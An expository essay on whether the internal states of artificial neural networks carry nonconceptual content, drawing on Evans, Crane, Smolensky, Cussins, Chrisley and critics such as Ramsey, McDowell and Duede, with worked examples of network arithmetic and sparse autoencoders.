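# Whether neural network representations carry nonconceptual content

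## Content without concepts: the idea and its terms

In the philosophy of mind, a state has nonconceptual content when it represents the world as being a certain way even though its subject may lack the concepts needed to describe that content. Gareth Evans introduced the notion into analytic philosophy in 1982, and others have since applied it to visual experience, to the unconscious stages of seeing and of understanding speech, and to the minds of infants and animals. It may also apply to artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind current language and image models. Their internal states vary with many properties of the text and images they process, from the orientation of an edge to the language of a sentence. Philosophers disagree about whether these states represent anything, and those who think they do disagree about whether their content is conceptual.

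### Content and its vehicles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* distinguishes two uses of the word "contents". The contents of a bucket are the things inside it, while the contents of a newspaper are what its stories convey. The second use is the relevant one for minds. A report that a bridge is closed is accurate if the bridge is closed and inaccurate otherwise, and this condition is the report's content. A visual experience of a cup to the left of a plate also has an accuracy condition, which is not met when the experience is an illusion.

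Tim Crane, in *The nonconceptual content of experience* (1992), starts from this minimal notion and shows how broad it is. If a tree with 70 rings is 70 years old, the rings carry the information that the tree is 70 years old, so they have content in the minimal sense. Some philosophers deny that such information is content. Crane uses the tree only as an illustration and leaves the question open. This question is harder to leave open for networks, because much of what is inside a trained network correlates with something outside it.

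The vehicle of a representation is what carries its content. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes it as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. On a map, the vehicle is the ink and the content is the layout of the land. A vehicle need not share the properties of its content. The word "red", for example, can be printed in black ink. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warned against projecting the properties of vehicles into what they represent, or the other way round. A network's activity consists of numbers that vary continuously, but this doesn't show that what it represents is continuous or too fine for concepts to capture.

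### What it takes to have a concept

In most of this literature, a concept is a constituent of thought. The thought that cheese is nutritious has the concepts *cheese* and *nutritious* as parts, roughly as a sentence has words. Concepts are abstract, but mastering one is a psychological achievement, and philosophers disagree about what mastery consists in.

Crane explains concepts by their role in inference. Nobody can have just one belief about cheese. Someone who believes that cheese is nutritious must also believe that it is edible, and arguably that it comes from milk, or the belief would not be about cheese. A thinker who believes that *a* is F, that *b* is F and that *a* is not *b* will also tend to conclude that at least two things are F, and this inference is valid only because the first two beliefs share a part, F. For Crane, concepts are the parts of beliefs that explain such inferences,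 and to have a concept is to have states that stand in these relations. His account does not specify the underlying mechanism, which he allows might be a connectionist network (the 1980s name for a neural network in the study of cognition).

Other standards are stricter or looser. Evans held that thought obeys a "generality constraint", under which anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Sean Kelly, in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?* (1998), considers a consistency requirement, under which someone who sees the same table ten times in the same conditions, but only sometimes classes it as a table, has a poor claim to having the concept *table*. Bermúdez and Macpherson, in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* (1998), defend a demanding standard: a concept user must be able to give justifications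 for some inferences, which takes language. On a much looser standard, one might say that having the concept of a dog is just being able to tell dogs from other things.

Much of what follows depends on the standard for having a concept. On the loosest standard, a program that sorts photographs of dogs from photographs of cats has the concept *dog*, which leaves little room for nonconceptual content anywhere. On the standard of Bermúdez and Macpherson, no infant has concepts, but a language model at least looks like a candidate, because it produces justifications at length.

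### The conceptual constraint, and Evans's shades of colour

Suppose a woman believes that her car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe what makes her belief true by listing particles and their positions, but that list would misreport what she believes, because she does not think of her car in that way. Cases like this motivate the principle that a specification of what someone thinks or says should use only concepts that the person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) calls this principle the conceptual constraint.

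The constraint rests on two ideas. The first is that a specification of content should be faithful to how the subject apprehends the world, and the second is that how a subject apprehends the world depends on the subject's concepts. A philosopher can reject the constraint by rejecting either one. Robert Stalnaker, for instance, rejects the first. He identifies the content of every belief with the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. Few believers have the concept of a possible world, so on his view all content is nonconceptual, and the term no longer distinguishes perception from belief. Most defenders of nonconceptual content want to keep that distinction, so they accept the first idea and deny that subjects can apprehend the world only through concepts.

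Evans's best-known passage on the subject shows why someone would want to do this. In *The Varieties of Reference*, the 1982 book, he asks whether it makes sense to credit people with "as many colour concepts as there are shades of colour" for their eyes to tell apart. Take two paint chips in neighbouring reds, red-27 and red-29. A person with ordinary colour vocabulary sees that they differ, yet has only the concept *red* for both. If the constraint holds, a report of what she sees may say only that each chip looks red, and then her two experiences come out alike, though to her they are not. A faithful report has to mention red-27 and red-29, which are concepts she lacks. (Conceptualists, who think perception is conceptual throughout, answer that she does have a concept for each chip, namely *that shade*.)

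Colour was only one of Evans's considerations. Kelly finds the phrase "non-conceptual information" first in a footnote, where Evans contrasts information from the senses with information from other people's testimony. Kelly distinguishes four things Evans might have meant by it: that perceptual content is common to humans and animals, that it does not depend on belief, that it is finer in grain than our concepts, and that it is sometimes bound up with action. The Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates the independence from belief, because two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Evans's example of the link with action is hearing where a sound comes from, which he thought consists partly in being ready to do certain things. A listener doesn't calculate which way to turn, and Evans thought it made no sense to suppose that two people might hear a sound as coming from the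 same direction and yet be disposed to turn opposite ways.

Crane's definition, adapted from a proposal by the philosopher Adrian Cussins, is that a state *S* has a nonconceptual content *P* if and only if a subject's being in *S* does not entail that the subject possesses the concepts that canonically characterise *P*. A characterisation is canonical if it reveals how the content presents the world. Even if thinking about Vienna is a brain state, a neuroscientist's description of that state is not canonical, because a person thinking about Vienna is not thereby thinking about neurons.

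The definition concerns which concepts a state requires, regardless of which ones the subject has. A colour expert who has the concept *red-27* can be in the same state as a novice who lacks it, and the state's content is nonconceptual for both. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a fact about the content itself or only about what it takes to be in the state. The definition is also easy to satisfy. The tree satisfies it because a tree needs no concept of a year to have 70 rings.

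### Where philosophers have lifted the constraint

Philosophers have argued most about nonconceptual content in perceptual experience, which is where the colour chips example belongs. Crane gives a simpler example, in which a child and a scientist look at a cathode ray tube from the same spot in the same light. The child has no concept of a cathode ray tube, but surely the tube looks much the same to both. Otherwise it would be hard to see how the child could learn to recognise one.

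The second domain is subpersonal processing, which is done by parts of a person's mind or brain and not by the person. David Marr's theory of vision, from around 1980, posits early visual states that register zero-crossings, a technical notion he used to explain how the visual system finds edges. Ordinary perceivers have never heard of zero-crossings. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition likewise credit speakers with tacit knowledge of grammatical rules that most speakers could not state, or even understand if a linguist stated them.

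The third case is infants and animals. Developmental psychologists explain babies' behavior by what the babies represent. In a 1987 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, infants got used to a screen that swung through 180 degrees. They then saw the screen swing with an object in its path, and their attention revived when the screen seemed to pass through the object. The usual explanation is that they represented the hidden object and expected it to block the screen. If babies have no concepts, that representation is nonconceptual.

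Evans would have disagreed with part of this. He accepted that creatures without concepts can be in states with nonconceptual content, but he thought such a state becomes a conscious experience only when it feeds into a system that thinks, reasons and applies concepts. His example was blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual brain guess well above chance about things they report not seeing. Bermúdez and Macpherson object that the case supports a different explanation, in which the information doesn't reach the patient's reasoning because the patient doesn't experience it. They seem right that blindsight alone cannot establish a rule for creatures that lack the kind of reasoning system Evans described. On either view, a state may have nonconceptual content without anyone experiencing anything.

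### Neural networks, step by step

A neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each unit has an activation, which is a number, and each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that settles how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function *g*:

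activation of *u* = *g*(*a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*w*ₙ)

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives an example in which an input with activation 1 and a weight of 0.02 adds 0.02 to the receiving unit's total input. With a threshold of 0.65, a total of 0.7 switches the unit fully on, while a total of 0.2 leaves it off. Many networks use smoother functions than this threshold.

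Units come in layers. Input units take in the data, output units give the result, and hidden units lie between them. An activation vector is the list of one layer's activations at one moment. One can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer.

Even a toy network with 100 inputs such as "has hooves" and 100 outputs such as "horse" has 10,000 weights if every input connects to every output, and nobody would want to set those by hand. Training sets them. The weights start out random, the trainer presents an example, and an algorithm compares the output with the desired one. For a network without hidden units, the rule is

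change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × input activation

so a connection from an active input grows stronger when the output was too low and weaker when it was too high. Backpropagation extends the rule to hidden layers by working out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. Large language models have billions of weights and a far more elaborate layout, but they too learn from an error signal. In their main phase of training, the error is the gap between the model's prediction of the next piece of text and the piece that actually came next. No one specifies what the hidden layers are to represent.

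Hidden units usually develop a distributed representation, a pattern over many units, each of which takes part in many patterns. NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce written English, is a standard example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, it developed one characteristic pattern across all the hidden units for vowels and another for consonants, with no single unit for either.

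### Features, and how researchers look for them

Researchers who study the insides of networks talk more about features than representations, and they use "feature" in two ways. A philosopher's forum post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, documents this inconsistency in two influential papers. Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) mostly treat features as things inside the network, such as curve detectors connected by weights, while Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly treat them as things a network detects, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. The post proposes distinguishing vehicle from content. It helps to keep "feature" for the property that the activity tracks, and to look for the vehicle in the activity itself.

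That vehicle is often a direction in the space of activations. In a layer with only two units, for example, one property might go with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another with (0.8, −0.6). If the activation vector is (3, 4), multiplying it by each direction entry by entry and adding the results gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 for the first property and 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0 for the second. The first property is strongly present and the second is absent, though both units are active and you couldn't tell this from either unit alone.

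In a real network nobody knows in advance which directions matter. There also seem to be more features than units, so directions overlap and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is one tool for pulling them apart. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. Its single hidden layer is typically far wider than the layer under study. Given an activation vector **x**, it computes hidden activations *f*₁ to *f*ₘ, none of them negative, and uses them to rebuild the vector as a sum of directions **d**₁ to **d**ₘ plus a constant **b**:

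**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ

In the basic version, training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the hidden activations. The second penalty pushes most of the *f*'s to zero, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each vector from a handful of the thousands or millions of directions available.

Researchers then collect the inputs on which a given *f* is highest, see what they have in common and attach a label, such as "sarcasm" or "legal text". This establishes only a correlation, so they also add or subtract the direction while the original network runs to see whether the output changes. Even so, the reconstruction is never perfect, and a wider autoencoder tends to split one feature into several narrower ones, so it is unclear whether the method recovers the network's own divisions or merely convenient ones. The label also comes from the researcher's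 stock of concepts. Calling a direction "sarcasm" doesn't show that the network has the concept of sarcasm, just as Marr's talk of zero-crossings doesn't show that ordinary perceivers have the concept of a zero-crossing.

Suppose an autoencoder finds a direction that is active on pictures of dogs and on sentences about them, and that increasing that activity makes the model talk about dogs. One view is that the activity has nonconceptual content: it represents dogs, or something finer that has no everyday name, without the network needing the concept *dog*. The content might instead be conceptual, if the direction enters into inference and combines with others as Crane's or Evans's standard requires. The answer could differ between an edge detector in an early layer and a direction deep in a language model. A third possibility is that the activity has no content, and the label "dog" records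 a correlation that is useful to the people studying the network.

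## The connectionist argument for nonconceptual content

The first sustained case for nonconceptual content in networks dates from around 1990, when networks were small and most models of the mind were programs that manipulated symbols. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, argued that the units of a network stand for things finer than the concepts people consciously use. Adrian Cussins, whose proposal lies behind Crane's definition, argued that a science built on such networks needs a kind of content not composed of concepts. He suggested that a theorist could specify this content by describing what a creature can do.

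### Smolensky's subconceptual level

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) contrasted neural networks with what he called the symbolic paradigm, which models the mind as a program. The program's symbols refer to things and have roughly the meanings of English words, and its rules operate on the symbols' form. Such programs are good models of a beginner following instructions step by step. Smolensky objected to the further assumption that skilled, unreflective activity, such as perception, fluent speech and an expert physicist's hunches, works the same way, only unconsciously.

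In Smolensky's alternative, the state of such a process is an activation vector, which changes according to equations that contain the connection weights. The concepts people consciously use correspond to distributed representations, not to single units. A complete, formal and precise description of the process is generally feasible only at the level of the units. He called this the subconceptual level and the activities of individual units subsymbols.

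Smolensky argued that a network's units should not stand for ordinary concepts because a model needs complexity in either its operations or its meanings. A symbolic program combines simple meanings with complicated operations. A network's operations are very simple, so he concluded that its units must have more complicated meanings. If each unit meant what a word means, a connection could record only how strongly two concepts go together, and he thought this far too weak for answering questions or judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

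One of Smolensky's examples is a 1986 model by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that turns English verbs into their past tenses. We would describe the task with words such as "go" and "went", but the model's units stand for phonetic features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A phonetician has these concepts, but a child can say "went" without them. If the child's brain has states with such contents, they are nonconceptual by Crane's definition, for the same reason as Marr's states that register zero-crossings. In this model, though, Rumelhart and McClelland chose the features from existing phonetic theory. Smolensky hoped that studying hidden units would show which features networks develop on their own.

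The model also offers an explanation of why children often say "went" at first, then switch to "goed", and only later return to "went". If the child has stored the rule that the past tense of "go" is "went", it is unclear why the child would lose it. The network does not store this rule as a separate item. The weights that produce "went" work well while the vocabulary contains only a few other verbs, most of them irregular. As more regular verbs are added, training pushes the same weights strongly toward producing "-ed", and the network has to learn "went" again within the larger vocabulary.

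### The coffee example

At a 1984 conference, Zenon Pylyshyn, a defender of the symbolic approach, suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee. Smolensky adopted the procedure and pointed out that its result depends on the container. The made-up table below adapts his features for the cup and adds some for a can of ground coffee. A 1 means the unit for that feature is active.

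| Microfeature | Cup with coffee | Cup without | Difference | Can with coffee | Can without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Metal cylinder with a lid | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
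| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Brown granules | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Brown granules touching metal | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |

The cup gives the coffee vector (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1) and the can gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). They share only the burnt smell. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is a common measure of their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is 1 ÷ (√4 × √3), or about 0.29. Smolensky also mentions a tree with coffee and a man with coffee, each of which would give a different vector.

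Paul Smolensky concluded that a pattern of activity has parts, but that the division into parts is approximate. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern for coffee that includes "brown liquid touching porcelain", a feature of the coffee and cup together. The coffee part also changes with its surroundings, whereas in a symbolic program the symbol *coffee* is the same in every expression. Smolensky thought the various coffee vectors had a family resemblance strong enough for the rest of the network to process them in similar ways. He was replying to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that networks lack the constituent structure that thought requires.

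Smolensky's example illustrates context dependence well, but it doesn't support the claim that the units represent something finer than concepts. Every row of the table is an ordinary English phrase, and anyone with the concepts *brown*, *liquid* and *porcelain* could describe the vectors. Smolensky admits that he should have used subconceptual features.

### Cussins's argument from abilities

In *The connectionist construction of concepts*, Cussins (1990) asked what theory of representation would suit networks like Smolensky's. Classical cognitive science had borrowed its theory from logic, in which symbols have a syntax (the forms on which rules operate) and a semantics (what the symbols stand for). Cussins objected that this theory supports only "conceptualist" explanation, which models psychological phenomena as relations among concepts, and between concepts and the devices a system uses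 to sense and act.

Logicians interpret a formal language by starting with a collection of objects and properties and assigning these to the symbols. A psychologist who adopts this method credits the thinker with representations of objects and properties from the start. The resulting theory may explain how someone reasons about cups, but it takes for granted that the thinker can represent cups as objects. The method also suits Smolensky's networks badly. If Smolensky is right, the exact explanation of what a network does lies at the level of units, and the units don't stand for the objects and properties this method would assign to them.

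Cussins (1992), in *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity*, sets out a different way to specify content, which he traces to Evans. Suppose someone sees a coffee mug and thinks that it is full. The mug, the liquid and the table belong to what Cussins calls the realm of reference, which determines whether the thought is true. The thinker's abilities to grasp the mug, follow it as it moves and notice changes in it belong to the realm of embodiment, as do the mechanisms behind those abilities. Philosophers normally specify a content by referring to the realm of reference. Cussins proposes that a theorist can instead refer to the realm of embodiment, because the mug's significance for the thinker lies in having these abilities available in experience, as knowledge of how to act on the mug and respond to it.

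On this proposal, the content can be nonconceptual because a creature might reach for a mug and track it without having the concept *mug*, or the concepts of reaching and tracking, which only the theorist needs. The realm of reference still settles truth, so the truth of "the mug is on the table" does not depend on anyone's ability to pick up mugs. The thinker is not thinking about abilities, and Cussins adds that the content is not itself an ability, just as a thought about a mug is not a mug. Christopher Peacocke's rival proposal specifies nonconceptual content by the ways in which surfaces could fill the space around a perceiver.

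The logician Gottlob Frege explained thought first and then explained experience in terms of it. Cussins reverses the order and tries to build thought out of experience. His theory changed somewhat between 1990 and 1992. By his own account, only the later version avoids assuming the mind in order to explain the world, or the world in order to explain the mind. In both versions, he takes nonconceptual content to come before concepts.

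Concepts develop as representation becomes less dependent on any one perspective. Chrisley and Holland (1994), in *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology*, follow Cussins in taking navigation as the standard case. An animal might be able to get to a spring from its den but be lost if it starts from the other side of the hill. Whatever it represents about the spring is tied to one route. If it then learns to get there from the river, from the ridge, and finally from anywhere in its territory, its abilities depend much less on where it happens to be, and they combine with its abilities to find other places. Chrisley and Holland call a representation objective if, for example, it presents a thing as able to exist unperceived. Representation that is not yet objective is "pre-objective". An animal with fully general navigational abilities would begin to meet Evans's generality constraint, at least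 for places.

Connectionism suits this account because a network's states can be more or less alike, and learning changes them in small steps. A network could therefore move gradually from states it can use on only one route to states it can use on any route, whereas a conventional symbolic program either has a symbol for the spring or lacks one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Cussins attributed ability-based content to the whole person's experience and saw a connectionist architecture as its natural complement at the subpersonal level. He was not arguing that hidden units have nonconceptual content. Smolensky's subsymbols belong to the subpersonal level. Smolensky supposed that only large patterns of activity that stay stable for some time are reflected in consciousness, so a single unit's activity would not be part of the experience Cussins wants to describe.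 The two theories fit together, which is a reason to favor combining them, but neither implies the other.

### A network that learns its way around

Ron Chrisley tried out the navigational part of the account in a 1993 paper, *Connectionism, Cognitive Maps and the Development of Objectivity*. His network, the Connectionist Navigational Map, learns to predict what a simulated agent will sense as it moves. The agent's world is a nine-by-nine grid. Each square gives the agent a "sensation" of four binary digits. There are only 16 possible sensations for 81 squares, so many squares produce the same one. The agent always faces north and can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. Chrisley and Holland used roughly the same setup in 1994.

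The network has two parts. The first, *T*, takes a code for the current location (five numbers) and a code for a move (four numbers) and produces a code for the new location. The second, *D*, turns a location code into a predicted sensation. If *a* is the code for the present location, the predicted sensation after a move north and then a move east is

*D*(*T*(*T*(*a*, north), east)).

During training, the agent makes a round trip from a home square and records its moves and sensations. The network then replays the trip, and backpropagation adjusts the weights wherever a predicted sensation differs from the recorded one. No one specifies the location codes in advance. The network does not receive the current sensation as an input, so it can track the agent's location only through its own codes.

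The network's code for a square generally depends on how the agent got there. If a route crosses itself, the network typically uses different codes for the crossing on the first and second visits. Saying that the first code represents *that square* would credit the network with too much, because nothing yet connects the code with the same square as reached another way. Chrisley calls this sort of state pre-objective.

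The 1993 study found that in many cases the two codes for a crossing came to function alike. What the network had learned to predict from one code then applied to the other, so the network could correctly predict the results of a path the agent had never taken. Chrisley took this as a step towards objectivity, since the code now depended on the place, regardless of the route taken to it.

Holland then reproduced the effect but found that the codes also converged for different squares that felt the same. The cause is *D*, which has difficulty producing different sensations from similar codes and so tends to use similar codes for similar sensations. A crossing feels the same on both visits, so the agreement of its two codes might have little to do with its being one place. Chrisley and Holland accept that the original result could, at least in some cases, be a lucky by-product of this tendency.

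They then asked which routes would make a network represent such lookalike squares differently. They expected the best results when the agent always enters a given square from the same side but leaves it in several directions. Entering from the same side should keep the codes for one square similar, and the different surroundings should make the codes for the two squares differ. They expected the worst results when the agent enters each square from many sides but always leaves it the same way, with a different exit for each square. The network then never has to predict two different outcomes for the same move, so it can use one code for both squares.

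To measure whether two codes *a* and *b* work alike, they compared the predictions that follow from them:

*F*(*a*, *b*) = −½ [ ‖*D*(*a*) − *D*(*b*)‖ + the average over the eight moves *m* of ‖*D*(*T*(*a*, *m*)) − *D*(*T*(*b*, *m*))‖ ]

Here ‖…‖ is the distance between two predicted sensations. The score is 0 if two codes lead to identical predictions for the current square and all its neighbours, and it falls as the predictions diverge. In one trained network, code A was closer to code B (0.74) than to code C (0.87), but it worked more like C, scoring −1.06 with C and −1.52 with B. A's predictions matched C's for five of the eight neighbouring squares and B's for four. The distance between two codes is therefore an unreliable guide to what the network does with them.

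The study makes it plausible that a network can come to depend less on the route without anyone giving it symbols for places. It is much weaker evidence about objectivity. The agent never turns, so the same move always has the same compass direction, which removes much of the difficulty a real animal has in finding its way. A sceptic could also describe everything the network does as predicting sensations from moves. No result requires us to add that it represents a square as existing while the agent is elsewhere. Chrisley and Holland call the world "deliberately impoverished" and use the network to clarify ideas in a simple case.

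### Specifying an experience with a robot

Any content that is not built from concepts is hard to describe, because we usually report content with a "that"-clause, as in "she sees that the mug is full", and such a clause is made of concepts. *Taking embodiment seriously* (1994) argues that this method fails for nonconceptual content and that a better one should draw on robot design, because such content is an aspect of a system with a body in an environment.

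Chrisley and Parthemore, in *Synthetic Phenomenology*, later took first steps in this direction for visual experience. They suggest replacing the clause with a depiction, which may evoke the experience in the viewer or only refer to it. Making suitable depictions by hand is impractical, so they propose generating them with a real or simulated robot that perceives and acts. They treat the robot as a model of a hypothetical organism and use its states, interactions and capacities to specify what that organism's visual experience is like.

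The robot need not have any experience for this to work. An overview with the same title, *Synthetic Phenomenology*, distinguishes attempts to characterise the experiences an artefact has or models from attempts to use an artefact to specify experiences, whoever has them. Chrisley and Parthemore's project is an attempt to do the second. It puts Cussins's idea into practice, and if it succeeded it would answer the complaint that nonconceptual content is impossible to state, but it would not show that the robot's own states have such content. It is also unclear how to check a depiction, since nobody knows how to describe the organism's experience independently.

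### Does the vehicle decide the kind of content?

Hurley warned against reading the properties of a vehicle into its content, and parts of the connectionist argument make this mistake easy. The appeal to fineness of grain is one example. The printed word "coffee" expresses a concept even though none of its letters means anything about coffee. Smolensky holds that, similarly, whole patterns of activity in a network correspond to the concepts people consciously use. A whole can therefore have conceptual content even if its parts are fine-grained. Smolensky also says that the units have finer meanings of their own, but that is a claim about content and needs separate support. In the past-tense model, it is true only because the researchers assigned those meanings to the units.

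Context dependence is no better as evidence. The *k* in "key" sounds different from the *k* in "cool", because the mouth is already preparing for the vowel, yet English speakers treat them as one consonant. The two coffee vectors might likewise be two vehicles for the single concept *coffee*, and Smolensky's remark that the network processes them in similar ways favours this reading. Alternatively, the vectors could differ in content, with one meaning *hot coffee in a cup* and the other *ground coffee in a can*, but people think about both with ordinary concepts. Content that varies with context may still be conceptual. The thought "It is cold here" is about a different place each time someone moves and thinks it again, but few philosophers would conclude that it contains no concepts.

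Part of the trouble is that it isn't obvious which items in a network are the vehicles of content. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, urges philosophers to state explicitly which items they take to be vehicles, and he argues from his own proposal that networks do represent. In the coffee example, if each activation vector is a vehicle, the table contains two vehicles for coffee. If the vehicle is a group of vectors that the rest of the network treats alike, the table may contain only one, and the differences within the group may have no content.

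Cussins avoids the mistake because he specifies content by abilities, not by the format of a code. But his argument has the opposite weakness, that the network hardly matters. By his test, a robot that can find a mug, follow it and pick it up has an equally good claim to nonconceptual content whether it runs on a conventional program or a network. An image classifier may have an extremely fine distributed code, but it cannot reach for anything or find its way anywhere. Connectionism's contribution to Cussins's theory is an account of how perspective-bound abilities might gradually become general. Chrisley's network gives modest support to this claim about learning.

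Showing that a state does not require concepts is also different from showing that its content is of a special kind, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Richard Heck. On the state view, "nonconceptual" means only that someone can be in the state without the relevant concepts, while on the content view it means that the content itself is not made of concepts, unlike the content of a belief. The child who says "went" without the concept of roundedness shows at most that the state is nonconceptual in the first sense. The content of the child's state could still be the same as that of a phonetician's belief. Josefa Toribio has argued that the first sense implies the second, because a specification of content has to be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world, and a creature without concepts can't apprehend it through them. This argument may work for an infant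 looking at a mug, but it is harder to apply to a single unit in a network, because a unit does not apprehend anything.

Smolensky sketched an account of what gives a network's states their content. In his account, a state represents the environment accurately to the extent that the system meets its goals. If the network's goal is prediction, a state is accurate to the extent that it leads to correct predictions. He adds that a failure generally cannot be attributed to any particular state or part of a state, since each works only as part of a large system of causes. This creates a difficulty for the subsymbols, because if nothing counts as an error in one unit's activity taken alone, that activity has no accuracy condition of its own. A phrase such as "brown liquid touching porcelain" then describes when the unit is active but does not yet give it a content.

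## Do network states have content at all?

If a hidden unit's activity has no accuracy condition, it represents nothing, so it has no content to classify as conceptual or nonconceptual. Several philosophers think that hidden units' activity has no accuracy conditions. Their reasons differ, so a reply that answers one argument may not answer the others.

### Ramsey's relays

In *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey (2007) poses what he calls the job-description challenge, which requires anyone who describes a physical state as a representation to explain how it serves as one in the system it belongs to. As a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, Ramsey asked connectionist researchers how their hidden units served as representations, and they often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?"

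The usual argument that network states have content is that a unit responds reliably to something and then influences what happens next. Ramsey calls this the receptor notion of representation and considers it too weak. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the shot, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger, because it is just a relay. Ramsey thinks hidden units are relays too, and that an explanation of what they do would lose nothing by leaving out the information they carry.

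Ramsey accepts representations of another sort, which he illustrates with imaginary cars on an S-shaped track. One car has rods that, when pushed inwards, turn the steering wheel the opposite way. Another has an internal groove, and a rudder sliding along it steers the front wheels. The groove stands in for the track, and the car gets round because the groove and track have the same shape. Ramsey thinks that symbolic programs often contain models of this kind and that connectionist theories generally don't supply them.

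*Representation Re-construed* replies that scientists never accept the absurd cases, because they ascribe receptor representations only to systems they regard as organisms. That may describe what biologists do, but it helps little with networks, because whether a network's states have content would then depend on whether someone is willing to regard the network as an organism.

Knoll makes the related claim that content adds nothing to explanations of highly encapsulated processes, which the rest of the system's knowledge cannot influence. If a circuit always turns the same pattern of light into the same output, whatever else the system has learned, a description of its causes and effects already predicts everything it will do. The early layers of a standard image classifier are a good example, since later layers send nothing back to them while the network processes a picture. States deep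 in a language model are a weaker example, because text from anywhere earlier in the prompt can change them.

### McDowell's frog

In *The Content of Perceptual Experience* (1994), John McDowell objects to attributing content literally to parts of an animal. A frog sees a fly, but the frog's retina and brain don't see anything. McDowell thinks that describing the signals between them as messages about flies can help to explain what enables the frog to see, but he holds that these subpersonal signals have only "as if" content. One can accept this without accepting his further thesis that all content is conceptual.

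The objection is more damaging for a network than for a frog's brain, because the frog itself sees. If an image classifier as a whole perceives nothing, its edge detectors do not enable perception, and their "as if" content is useful only to the people who study them.

No experiment could settle whether network states have content, since McDowell can accept every prediction that follows from describing them as representations. The disagreement is about whether a state can have accuracy conditions without a subject to whom things appear a certain way. Anyone who thinks that Marr's early visual states literally register zero-crossings has already accepted that it can, and would need some other reason to deny content to networks.

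### Hutto and Myin on covariation

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that states inside organisms covary with things outside them, but deny that covariation amounts to content. As Crane's tree example shows, if odd weather gives a tree two rings in one year, a forester who counts them will get its age wrong, but the rings themselves do not misrepresent it. They could misrepresent it only if they presented the tree as being a certain age, which covariation alone does not make them do. Rupert's *Representation and Mental Representation* (2018) groups Hutto and Myin with Ramsey as critics who think causal and informational theories fail by naturalists' own standards, because these theories do not provide content-bearing units with a suitable explanatory role.

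Hutto and Myin do not think biological function is enough for content either. A heart that stops pumping fails to perform its function, but nothing about it is false. They attribute content only to creatures that have mastered shared practices, above all language, in which people can hold one another to standards of truth.

### Duede on units, and a wholesale rejection

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, makes the narrower claim that no one has good reason to assign meanings about the world to a network's individual units, layers and weights. He grants that activation patterns are representations in the functional sense common in neuroscience, and that a whole network represents its subject matter in the way a highly idealised scientific model does. For example, physicists have modelled fluids as points moving on a grid in separate time steps, and such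 a model can get the large-scale flow right although nothing in the water corresponds to the grid.

Duede's argument starts from distributed representation. If every unit takes part in representing everything, then altering one weight alters the contribution of every unit. Adding a single training example or repeating the same training would be enough to cause such a change. A unit can hardly be said to have a meaning that shifts so easily. Duede's example is a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a material from its elements. Its developers saw that the early layers grouped elements by their place in the periodic table and that later ones reflected interactions between elements, and they concluded that the network had learned some chemistry. Duede objects that this conclusion assumes that the layers represent such things. A classifier that seems to recognize eagles by their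 appearance may be relying on the blurred backgrounds of wildlife photographs.

Instability between training runs does not show that a state lacks content within one run. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, but it has a definite meaning in each language. Similarly, a network's weights normally stay fixed after training, so a state can have a stable content within that network. The argument from instability is also weaker against directions in activation space than against single units. But it does show that a suggestive pattern of activity is not enough evidence of content.

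Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, reject representation in deep learning altogether. They point out that a programmer decides what a one or a zero in a given cell of a conventional computer stands for, but nobody does this for hidden layers, and they see no technical reason to think a network does it for itself. Engineers do extract activation vectors, call them representations of the input and reuse them for other tasks. Beckmann and colleagues argue that such a vector is a representation only for the engineer. It belongs to one particular image, not to a general property, and nobody can recover the image perfectly from the vector alone. They propose describing networks with concepts drawn from first-person experience instead.

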